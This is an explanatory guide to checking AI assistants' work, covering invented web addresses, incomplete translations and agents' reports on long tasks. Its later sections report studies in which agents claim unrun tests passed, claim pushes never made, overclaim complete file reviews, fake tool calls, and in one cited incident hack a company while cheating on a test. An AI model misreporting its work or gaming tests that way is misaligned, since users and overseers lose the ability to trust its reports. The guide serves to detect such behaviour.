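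A dead link wastes a little time, but it becomes dangerous if a criminal registers the invented domain (the main part of a web address, such as example.com) and puts a fake login page or harmful software there. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "phantom squatting". It gave two small models released in 2025 a total of 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% of them led to no working site, and security systems flagged 13,229, or 0.6%, as malicious.

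Unit 42 designed its prompts to make chatbots invent addresses, so ordinary users should expect lower rates. Its count of the domains open to attackers is also doubtful. It reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, but says that only about 87,630 of the dead addresses used an unregistered main domain. Each address has only one main domain, so the count should be no higher than about 87,630. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells protection against such attacks.

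However, a smaller test by the security company Netcraft found many wrong addresses even with ordinary questions. According to Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages*, Netcraft asked chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands. Of the domains they gave, 66% belonged to the right brand and 5% to unrelated businesses. The other 29% were unregistered, parked (held without a real site) or inactive.

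If an assistant says your document is on another website, it's safer to read the domain before clicking. If you use that service, you can open it from your own bookmark and look for the file in your account. If you don't, the assistant had no obvious way to put your file there, and you should not enter a password or install anything to get it. The full address also matters, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* warns that a link can contain information from your conversation, which the site receives when you click.

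### When to ask for text instead

For a letter, a summary or a few pages of prose, users are often better off asking for the text in the chat from the start. The reply then contains the work itself, so they can read it immediately and paste it into a document without relying on a sandbox, link or storage that could fail. Asking for the text in the chat also makes sense after two failed downloads, or when the only link leads to an unfamiliar site.

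A ten-page treatment may be too long for one reply, so the user could ask for two or three scenes at a time in the chat and tick them off against the outline. The user would lose the formatting and have to assemble the document. A plain table can also go in the chat, but a spreadsheet with working formulas or a set of slides has to be a file. The user can ask for one sheet or three slides first, then request the rest once that file opens correctly.

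## Checking that a translation is complete

One ChatGPT user asked GPT-4o to translate an article from an English-language journal, then tried a text from another journal. GPT-4o replied only that the translation was still in progress, and the user never got a complete one. That user knew the work was unfinished. It is harder to tell whether a translation is complete when the file comes with the message "Your translation is ready", because people often request translations into languages they can't read.

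An assistant may describe any of these results as finished:

| Result | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Nothing translated | An empty file, or the original text again |
| Only the beginning translated | Text that stops early, perhaps in the middle of a sentence |
| Passages summarised | Chapters with the right headings that are much too short |
| Passages left in the source language | Stretches of text that the user can read |
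| Single sentences dropped | Normal paragraphs, and the right number of them |

Empty translations are easy to notice and seem to be rare. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a study of translation between English and African languages, found that models seldom returned empty output, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did in under 10% of cases for Yorùbá and Zulu. Dropped sentences are much harder to find because the remaining text still reads well.

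### Why long documents lose text

A model can write only a limited amount in one reply. Developers state this limit in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which are often shorter than a word. Three English words take roughly four tokens. If a book has 600 paragraphs of about 80 words each, an English translation of similar length would be about 48,000 words, or about 64,000 tokens.

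Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from 2024, can take in 131,072 tokens but write only 8,192 in one reply, according to *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). It could read the whole book at once but would need at least eight replies to translate it. Leading commercial models now have much higher limits, which developers list in each model's documentation, though a chat app may apply a lower one.

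The target language also affects how much fits in a reply. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) reports about 345,000 tokens in 70,846 words of Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. At nearly five tokens per word, 8,192 tokens would hold only about 1,700 words. Most modern languages probably need fewer tokens per word, but a translation that fits in one reply in English may not fit in another language.

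A model may also stop well before it reaches the limit. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of matching classical texts with their translations, cites earlier research that found that the length a model can reliably write depends on the examples in its later training, and that splitting a long job into parts helps.

Translation software often splits documents into parts, but it can lose text where it joins them. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a web-based system that had this problem. When a connection broke, an early version kept the sentences it had already received and tried to resume from the next one. Sometimes it resumed in the wrong place and skipped a sentence, but the translation still looked continuous.

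Text can also drop out of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The window has to hold the document, the conversation and the translation so far, so in a long chat the app may leave out the oldest text, including the start of the document. Even when everything fits, models use the middle of a long input less reliably than its beginning and end, and they translate later sentences worse than earlier ones, according to earlier research cited in *When Do Agents Help?*.

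Finally, the document may not have reached the model in full. OpenAI's status page has listed elevated errors for ChatGPT file uploads, and software that extracts text from a scanned PDF can miss a column or a page. Before the work starts, the user can ask the assistant to quote the document's last sentence. A wrong answer means there was a problem reading the document, but this check can't detect text missing from the middle.

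### How much text models leave out

Several studies have found that models omit more when they translate more text at once. In *DelTA*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 translate 12 TED talks from English into Chinese, and varied how many sentences it received in each request. It left out no sentences when it received one or five at a time, two in total when it received 10, eight when it received 30, and ten when it received 50. Ten sentences across 12 talks averages less than one per talk, so a reader could easily miss the omissions.

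Some models newer than GPT-3.5 had similar trouble with longer pieces. Wang, Ding and colleagues had seven open-weight models translate a Chinese novel in pieces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. They split the original and the translation into sentences, matched the two sets automatically, and counted the sentences that had no match because the model had omitted or invented something. Most of the models got sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. At 4,000, EuroLLM stopped translating and wrote a summary in English instead. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was much more consistent across lengths.

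The matching method probably undercounts omissions. When the researchers deleted 10% of the sentences from some test translations, it reported only 5.8% as unmatched.

Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, compared the lengths of machine and human translations. For the ten longest documents in their test, translations made in a single reply were clearly shorter than the human versions. Translating a paragraph or so at a time reduced the gap. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, cite earlier research showing that models still leave text out of very long documents. In their tests of nine models, including GPT-5.2, they split any document longer than 2,048 words into pieces of about that length.

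The best evidence on more recent commercial models comes from a preprint by Metzger and colleagues. In May 2026 they had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 translate 1,700 short Pali passages into English. Each request contained about 3,000 tokens of Pali, and each passage had an ID that the model had to return with its translation. All four models returned the full set.

Some of the translations still lacked text. The researchers used software to pick out the 1,203 that differed most from three published human translations, and a panel of three other models judged them. The panel found major errors in 169, most commonly omission or truncation, with 52 cases. Grok produced 48 of these, and the other three translating models produced the remaining four across 5,100 translations.

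These counts are rough. The panel did not judge the translations that were closer to the human ones, and it caught only two-thirds of the major errors in a sample that one of the researchers also judged. But the gap between Grok and the others is large, which suggests that users should not assume one model is as thorough as another.

These studies measured missing text, but none tested whether the models claimed to have translated everything, so they don't show how often chatbots falsely claim a translation is complete. A user who receives a shortened translation without a warning will still assume it is complete.

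### Checks for someone who cannot read the translation

The user can start by counting the paragraphs and headings in both documents. Word shows the number of paragraphs in its word count window. A large difference needs an explanation, though the assistant may have merged short paragraphs without losing any text. Counting also won't reveal sentences dropped from within a paragraph, or a summary that has one short paragraph for each original one.

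The user can next compare the last paragraphs. If the original ends with a date or a person's name, the translation should too. If it ends with neither, the user can paste the last paragraph into a separate translation program. Comparing the endings catches a translation that stops early, but not one that leaves out text in the middle. Yu describes a worse case, in which a model drops most of the paragraphs and returns a fluent ending.

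The user can look for passages in the translation by searching for their numbers and names. If the original mentions 1,847 soldiers in chapter six, the user can search the translation for that number. The search may miss a translated passage because the translation writes "1.847" or spells the number out, and names may change when the alphabet does. Names can also vary within one translation. Using an automatic count, Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 translated the TED talks one sentence at a time, about a quarter of repeated names did not match their first translation. This check does not cover passages without names or numbers, and it may not detect a good summary, which may keep most of both.

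The user can find passages left in the source language by searching for that language's common words. For example, a translation from English into Spanish should contain few instances of "the" outside titles and quotations. This works less well when the two languages share many short words.

A translation that is much shorter than expected may be a summary. *AFRIDOC-MT* counted a translation as too short if it was under 70% of the length of a human one, and as too long if it was over 143%. A user usually has only the original to compare with, and some languages need more words than others, so these broad limits are only a starting point. For Chinese or Japanese, counting characters makes more sense than counting words.

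A user can work out a better ratio from the document itself. Suppose the first chapter has 4,000 words in the original and 4,600 in the translation, and a careful check finds nothing missing. The ratio is 1.15, so the translation of another 4,000-word chapter should have around 4,600 words. If it has only 2,400, the assistant has probably summarised or skipped part of the chapter. A loss of 5% would lower the count to 4,370, which could easily be normal variation.

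Average length is a particularly poor guide to small gaps. In the study by Metzger and colleagues, Grok made nearly all the major omissions, yet its translations were on average about 6% longer than the human ones. Among the translations the panel judged, length was only weakly correlated with major errors (−0.12).

The user can also have samples of the translation translated back into a language they know. A different program or a new chat is best for this, since a model that still has the original in its context could fill in the gaps. Translating back can reveal a summarized passage or a missing sentence, but only if the user compares the result with the original line by line. It can also introduce new mistakes.

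Giving both documents to a model and asking what is missing may be unreliable, because models have done badly at related tasks on long texts. In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini to match the words of a text with those of its translation. Its error rate on single sentences ranged from 18% to 63%, depending on the languages, but on whole documents it was at least 93% for every language pair. Matching larger units is easier, but in *When Do Agents Help?* a model given a single request found only 71.5% of the matches in whole documents, and as few as 49% in one text.

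Models may also be worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this with answer keys, not translations. A small Qwen2.5 model caught 70.6% of the wrong answers the researchers had added, but only 10.0% of the correct answers they had removed. The largest version caught 37.5% of the removed answers but also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each key that was already correct. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) found that models miss many errors when they evaluate long translations. If a user does ask a model to compare the texts, comparing a few paragraphs at a time will work better than comparing a whole book at once.

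### An example: 600 paragraphs become 552

Suppose the 600-paragraph book has 12 chapters of 50 paragraphs each, and the translation has 552 paragraphs. The user can tell from the count alone that 48 paragraphs, or 8%, are missing or have been merged with others.

An automatic check might not catch missing paragraphs. The check in Yu's system rejects a translation for missing text only if it keeps fewer than 70% of the source's paragraphs and has less than 15% as many characters as the source. Yu chose these limits to catch catastrophic losses. A translation that kept 92% of the source's paragraphs would pass.

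The user then counts each chapter separately. If the first 11 chapters have 50 paragraphs each and the last has two, the translation almost certainly stopped early. If every chapter has 46, the assistant may have merged paragraphs or dropped some throughout the book. An 8% drop in length would suggest lost text, but it is small enough that the user should look for some of the paragraphs directly.

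The user should pick paragraphs from the original and look for them in the translation, because a sample taken from the translation can't include anything that was left out. To check paragraph 300, which is about halfway through the original, the user can go to the middle of the translation and look for the paragraph's names and numbers, or have that part translated back.

A few checks can miss quite a large loss. If 5% of the paragraphs are missing from the translation, each random check of the original has a 95% chance of picking a paragraph that was translated. A user who makes 20 checks therefore has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one gap. They would need 59 checks to raise this to 95%.

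| Share of paragraphs missing | Chance that 20 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 8% | 81% | 36 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

These figures hold only if the user notices whenever a paragraph they check is missing. They are also calculated as if each check were independent, which slightly understates the chance of finding a gap in a 600-paragraph book. If 59 random checks find nothing, the translation could still have a few gaps, but it is unlikely to be missing 5% or more of the paragraphs.

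Missing text often comes in blocks. A reply that reaches its length limit loses everything after that point, and software that fails on one part of a document may lose the whole part. A random sample is no better at finding 30 consecutive missing paragraphs than 30 scattered ones, but a checker who expects a block can look first at the end of the document, then at the first and last paragraphs of each chapter, because software often splits documents between chapters.

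If those are all present, the user can check every 30th paragraph of the original. That takes 20 checks and is certain to find any block of 30 or more missing paragraphs, whereas 20 random checks would find a block of 30 only 64% of the time. A single missing paragraph is still easy to overlook this way.

### Ordering a translation so that gaps show

In the OpenAI forum thread *Chat GPT for translation has somehow become even worse*, a member shared instructions for translating a 122-page German book into Spanish. They told ChatGPT to translate everything without summarising, to include every table, and to go chapter by chapter if the book was too long. The member tried only two chapters, so we don't know whether the whole translation would have been complete. The instructions are sensible, but the user would still have to check whether ChatGPT had followed them.

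Numbering the paragraphs makes a translation much easier to check. The user adds a typed number to each paragraph of the original, then sends an instruction such as "Translate paragraphs 1 to 25 in full. Start each one with its number, and do not merge or summarise them. If you cannot translate a paragraph, write its number and 'not translated'." The user can spot a missing number without knowing the language, and can check each batch before asking for the next.

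For the 48,000-word book, batches of 25 paragraphs would contain about 2,000 words each, so the job would take 24 requests. Smaller batches are safer for completeness, but they can make the translation worse. When Tan and colleagues had a model score translations out of 100, GPT-5.2 got 90.0 for translating pieces of up to about 2,048 words and 83.4 for translating sentence by sentence. With a weaker model, shorter pieces may be worth trying. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) split talks into pieces of 256 to 512 tokens and measured how much a small Qwen2.5 model's translations overlapped with a human's. Splitting raised the score from 25.9 to 30.0 when the model translated out of English, but made almost no difference when it translated into English.

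Giving the assistant the whole document before the first batch, if it fits, also helps. Hu and colleagues found that this generally improved translations made in parts, probably because the model had access to the later text. A short list of agreed translations for names should keep them consistent between batches.

Professional-style systems work in parts too. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) divided its books into 441 pieces across 35 runs and had AI agents translate and revise them repeatedly. The logs cover 31 of the runs and record 19 failures among 2,930 agent jobs. Someone using an ordinary chatbot has no such log but can use the paragraph numbers to see which parts to request again.

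A translation can include every paragraph number and still omit part of a paragraph. Grok returned every ID for the Pali passages but left text out of some of them. In each batch, the user should therefore look for paragraphs that are unusually short compared with the original, and have one or two of them translated back.

It is best to ask for missing text by paragraph number, because a general request to improve the translation is unlikely to restore it. Tan and colleagues found that such requests mostly made translations more fluent, with limited and unreliable gains in accuracy. If paragraphs 212 to 225 are missing, the user can send those 14 paragraphs again and insert the new translation between 211 and 226.

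## Checking an agent's report of a long task

An agent working on a long job, such as reviewing a folder of contracts or repairing a program, may make dozens of tool calls before it writes its final report. A user who did not watch it work can check the report against the transcript.

### Two claims and their logs

One coding agent in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported, "All tests pass." Software tests are small programs that check whether a larger one behaves correctly, and they give a result only when they are run. Its log contained twelve actions. The agent read files in some of them and searched the test files for particular text in the rest, but it never ran the tests.

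Another agent reported, "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local," meaning that it had sent its changes to a shared copy of the project. The agent had read some files, made three edits, and run two commands that list changes without sending them. The log contained no push, so anyone who opened the shared copy would probably have found the old version.

To check claims like these, a user works out what action would make the claim true and looks for it in the log. Some claims pass this check, such as one agent's claim that it had posted a comment on a proposed change, which matched a command in the log. Claims with numbers can be harder to check. When agents reported "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests", the logs showed only a handful of edits, and nothing in them confirmed the numbers.

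A missing action is weaker evidence if the log is incomplete. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to find places in coding sessions where an agent had gone wrong and the developer had objected. (They are a different group from the Tang and colleagues who studied empty commitments.) The model then checked its own findings in a second pass and rejected 13,778 of 29,896. The most common reason, in over a third of the rejections, was that the agent might have done the supposedly skipped work outside the chat log.

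A user can guard against this mistake by checking the log for earlier actions of the same kind. If it shows two pushes in the morning but none after the afternoon's edits, the agent probably didn't push those edits.

Some products display a simpler record of changes. Google AI Studio users have complained, in the forum thread *When I build an app, gemini constantly lies to me*, that Gemini says it has updated or deleted files that have not changed. In *AI Studio refuses to make updates to files*, a user noticed that a table of changes appeared after a successful update but not after the failed ones. Users who know to look for this table can spot a failed update without reading any code. But the model may not be at fault. In *Google AI studio thinks it's updating files*, someone replying to ivanbaluta blamed the same symptom on a bug that kept the site from applying the model's output to the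 files.

### How often agents misreport a file review

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench to measure how often agents overclaim. They gave agents five jobs that each involved reviewing many files and writing a short report. They planted defects in the files to see what the agents missed.

| Job | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
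| Review the settings of a cloud computing system | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments program is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 |

The researchers tested eight commercial models, each in its own company's agent software, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The jobs were long but possible, with no broken tools or missing files, and each job's files fitted within the context windows of all eight commercial models. The prompts did not mention a test and asked the agents to say how they had scoped their reviews.

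The rule for counting a file as "touched" was lenient. The agent had to receive only one line that appeared in no other file. That line could come from a search result, but seeing just the file's name didn't count. The researchers applied this rule automatically, without using a model to judge.

If an agent had left any file untouched, an LLM judge (a language model used to assess another model's work) classified its report. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's final message, any report it had saved and the lists of touched and untouched files. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or explicitly claimed a complete review. The judge classified all 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report was an omission or an overclaim, both of which count as misleading. This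 shows that the judge was consistent, but not that its classifications were correct.

The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of all runs. Their reports were misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the other 19.6%. Across all runs, 54.6% ended in a misleading report. This figure may be more useful to a user, who doesn't know in advance whether a review is incomplete.

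Every model misled in more than half of its incomplete runs:

| Model | Touched every file | Explicit overclaims, among incomplete runs | All misleading reports, among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 82.5% |
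| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 96.2% |

Grok-4.6 rarely claimed to have done a complete review when it had not, but it often didn't mention the files it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 either admitted that it had skipped files or denied it.

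Some of the overclaims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments program, "not a sample", although it had not opened 46 of them.

The omissions are harder to spot because each statement in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. An agent can list and compile a file without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21. When an agent says it covered, evaluated or checked a set of files, a user should ask which ones it opened.

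An honest report of a partial review can show the user where to continue. In one run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line. It named the folders those 74 came from and called the unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

### Whether agents should have to read everything

An agent with 519 documents and a one-page plan to write may be doing the job well if it reads the index, opens the urgent items and searches the rest for key terms, as a person might sensibly do.

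Smyth and colleagues define a misleading report by how the agent describes its reading. If an agent reads selectively and says so, its report counts as an admission. Skipping most of a file never counts as an overclaim if at least one unique line reached the agent.

The rule gives agents credit for a lot of text they never read. They received every measurable line in only 19.3% of runs. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. It had received at least one line from each proof but only 57% of the lines overall, and the study counted the review as complete. Under a stricter rule, the study would have counted more reports as misleading.

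The omissions are more open to dispute. For the planning job, Gemini opened 24 of the 519 files and wrote that it had "evaluated" 210 items by filtering them for fixed dates, top priorities and recent changes. The study counted this as an omission, though a careful reader might have inferred from "filtering" that Gemini had not opened everything. But the prompt had asked the agents how they scoped their work, so leaving out a large gap is harder to excuse. Even if we excuse every omission, 35.9% of all runs still count as explicit overclaims.

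### What the unread files contained

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, so an honest report does not indicate a thorough review. The type of report does not account for all of the difference, because these rates combine five jobs of different difficulty. For example, admissions were more common in the proof job, where the defects were harder to find.

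Reading the lines needed to identify a defect made a far bigger difference. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all those lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% when any were missing.

Even with the evidence available, agents missed about one defect in six. When the researchers gave a model a single proof that contained an error, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and approved the proof. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A transcript could not expose this mistake, because it would show that the agent had opened the right file, so someone would have to read the proof to find it.

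These rates come from demanding jobs and may not hold for all agent work. The researchers made the file collections large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. They also designed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude models. The study is a preprint, and the researchers have kept the files private to keep them out of future models' training data.

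### Reviews that agents divide among themselves

Some agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents that do the work and send back their findings. An agent might use subagents to get through 240 proofs, but it then has to report on work it did not do itself.

Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude models and three GPT models in 1,200 further runs. The prompt required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the rest. The researchers counted anything a subagent read as read by the main agent.

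| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Explicit overclaims, among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| All misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The researchers conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty, since the reviews that were still incomplete were more often misleading. But so few reviews were left incomplete that misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. Letting an agent use subagents for a large review therefore makes sense, provided the user still checks which files the subagents opened.

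### What real coding sessions show

OverclaimBench uses invented jobs. For real ones, researchers have relied heavily on *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding sessions by developers who agreed to have them recorded. A logging tool called Entire.io saves the developer's messages, the agent's replies, and the tool calls with their results, and links each session to the code the developer kept. The developers are early adopters working on public projects, and sessions they abandoned may have left no log.

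Three studies of agents' reports use SWE-chat. They draw on overlapping sessions, and one began with cases that another had labelled, so they are not fully independent. They also measure different things, so their percentages are easy to misuse.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the average report mentions about one in eleven logged actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Leaving an action out does not make a report false, and a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

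They also found that when agents departed from their plans, the order of events in their reports tended to resemble the original plan more than the actual work. The measure is coarse because the reports contain so few claims, but the finding gives users a reason to compare a report with the log, since a report that matches the agent's plan may just be repeating it.

The researchers had a model judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims. It found no support for 35.3% of the claims, but the researchers draw no conclusion from this figure. In a check of 99 claims, the model found support for 66 and a human reader for 36, and the two agreed on 56%. The human result is not a rate of false claims either, because the researchers chose the 99 to cover the model's different verdicts and a claim may be true even if the log does not support it.

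Tang and colleagues combined SWE-chat with a larger set of public chat histories, for a total of 20,574 sessions. They counted only problems that developers had complained about in the chat, and called these misalignment episodes. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. In one, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten of its tasks were done, but the developer then got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

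The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It represents about 3,640 episodes, which would have affected at most 18% of sessions even if each came from a different one. But the count leaves out false reports that developers did not notice, or that they fixed without comment.

The share of episodes that involved misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became less frequent per message. Part of the rise may have occurred because command-line sessions became more common in the data in the later months. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within each type of session, the rise was too small to rule out chance.

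Developers usually had to intervene to get problems fixed. The agent corrected itself without a complaint in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds where the chat showed a resolution.

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring how often reports contain false claims. They sampled sessions from SWE-chat whether or not anyone had complained, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the session's earlier records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of these contained two or more. The 162 include reports whose only fault was minor, such as a wrong number of files. Some claims remained unresolved. The researchers describe the figure as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

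### When the agent did something, but not what it claimed

In this section's first two examples, the agent had not taken the action it reported. Yang and colleagues show that a claim can also be false when the log records a successful action. They were able to settle 339 of the challenged claims they collected, and they sorted these into four categories. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

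| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "All changes are in place" after updating one form, but other controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent said a program never prints a certain message in test mode, and the user had output showing that it does |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported that a to-do list had grown from six items to 14, but it had ten |
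| Evidence from the wrong place or version | 8.3% | An agent reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the old one |

In another case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the wrong copy of the project, so the requested change had not reached the right one. Searching the log for a push would not have caught the mistake, because the log did contain one. The user noticed because the project's website still showed a conflict.

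An agent sometimes runs commands that hide evidence of errors. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the line saying how many files were checked. It then reported "All clean." A later check found an error and showed that the program can print the same line when there are problems. A user should therefore read a tool's full result, if it is available, before accepting an agent's summary.

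After the user objected to such a claim, sorting it out took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, and an average of 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times exclude what the user spent reading and typing.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the records that precede it. They gave the model instructions based on their categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

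| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Some of its alarms were too strict. For example, it flagged a claim because nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that a successful command normally creates. The researchers both wrote the categories and labelled the test claims, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. The result supports using specific questions to check a report, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the categories.

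### A procedure for checking a report

A user who has both the report and the transcript can check the report against the transcript one claim at a time. Suppose a small business wants to cancel supplier contracts before they renew, and asks an agent to read all 40 and list those that renew automatically this year. The agent reports that it read all 40, found six that renew automatically, saved the six in a spreadsheet and found no renewal clause in the other 34.

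1. **List the claims separately.** The business has four to check. "I reviewed the contracts and saved the results" would contain at least two, and one could be true without the other.

2. **Start with the claims that affect a decision.** Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that determine what people accept or build on. The business will do nothing about the 34 contracts, so a mistake there could cost it another year's fees. A mistake about the other six is less dangerous, because someone will read those contracts before cancelling them.

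3. **Name the record before looking for it.** If the agent read a contract, some of its text should appear in a tool result. Deciding this first makes it harder to accept a list of file names as proof.

4. **Find the record and check what it refers to.** It should concern the right file and version, and any test should come after the last change. Searching the transcript for each contract's name is quicker than reading it from beginning to end. In this example, the business finds text from 31 contracts, but only the names of the other nine.

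5. **Ask for the missing work by name.** The business can tell the agent to open those nine contracts and quote the clause about renewal or ending the agreement from each. It can then compare the nine quotations with the contracts.

The agent did open the other 25 contracts that it said had no renewal clause, but it may have misread some or seen only part of them. The business should check those with the highest fees itself, then a few of the rest.

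Other common claims should leave records too:

| The agent's claim | The record to look for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | A command that ran the tests after the last edit, with its results | A search of the test files, or a run before the last edit |
| "I pushed the changes" | A successful push, and the changes in the shared copy you named | A list of changes, or a push to a different copy |
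| "The new version is live" | The new version's number on the live site | A health check of the old version |
| "The problem is fixed" | The action that used to fail, now working | An edit that was meant to fix it |
| "I emailed the client" | The message in your Sent folder | A draft |

If the transcript is missing or incomplete, the user can often check the result directly by opening the shared copy of the project or the Sent folder. This is also wise for any claim with serious consequences, even when the transcript looks complete. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from that incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Someone checking a contract review is unlikely to meet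 anything so extreme, but an email in the Sent folder or a change in the shared copy is still better evidence than a line in the agent's transcript.

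## Asking the assistant, or a second model, whether the work was done

Reading a transcript takes time, and many chatbots don't show one. A user may instead ask the assistant "Did you really do this?" or paste the conversation into another chatbot and ask that one. Either answer takes seconds to get, but it is only more generated text, and the few tests of such answers have mostly found them too favourable to the assistant.

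### Asking the assistant

In the best-known case, in April 2025, Transluce, an AI research organisation, investigated OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that it claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and defended those claims when challenged. OpenAI has since changed its training to discourage such claims, but Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. The researchers chose not to question the agents afterwards, so we don't know how many would have admitted that the reviews were incomplete if asked.

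A preprint by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, comes closer to testing this shortcut on newer models. The researchers had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. They then showed each solution to a second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, and asked how likely the solution was to be correct.

| Model | Tasks it solved | Average chance of success it predicted |
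|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

A model can be too optimistic overall and still give better work higher scores. Researchers measure how well the scores separate successes from failures with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The three models had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, so their scores gave almost no help in picking out the failures.

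This differs slightly from asking an assistant about its own work in the same chat, because the second copy had not done the work. The question was also whether the work was correct, not whether a report about it was true. But a user who asks "Is it finished and working?" wants to know much the same thing.

Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by asking the reviewer to look for bugs first. With the ordinary question, reviewers gave 72% of the failed work at least a 70% chance of being correct. That share fell to 45% when they looked for bugs. In one task, the agent had to make an identifier appear in an online library's search results, and its one-line fix failed. The ordinary reviewer found the fix plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

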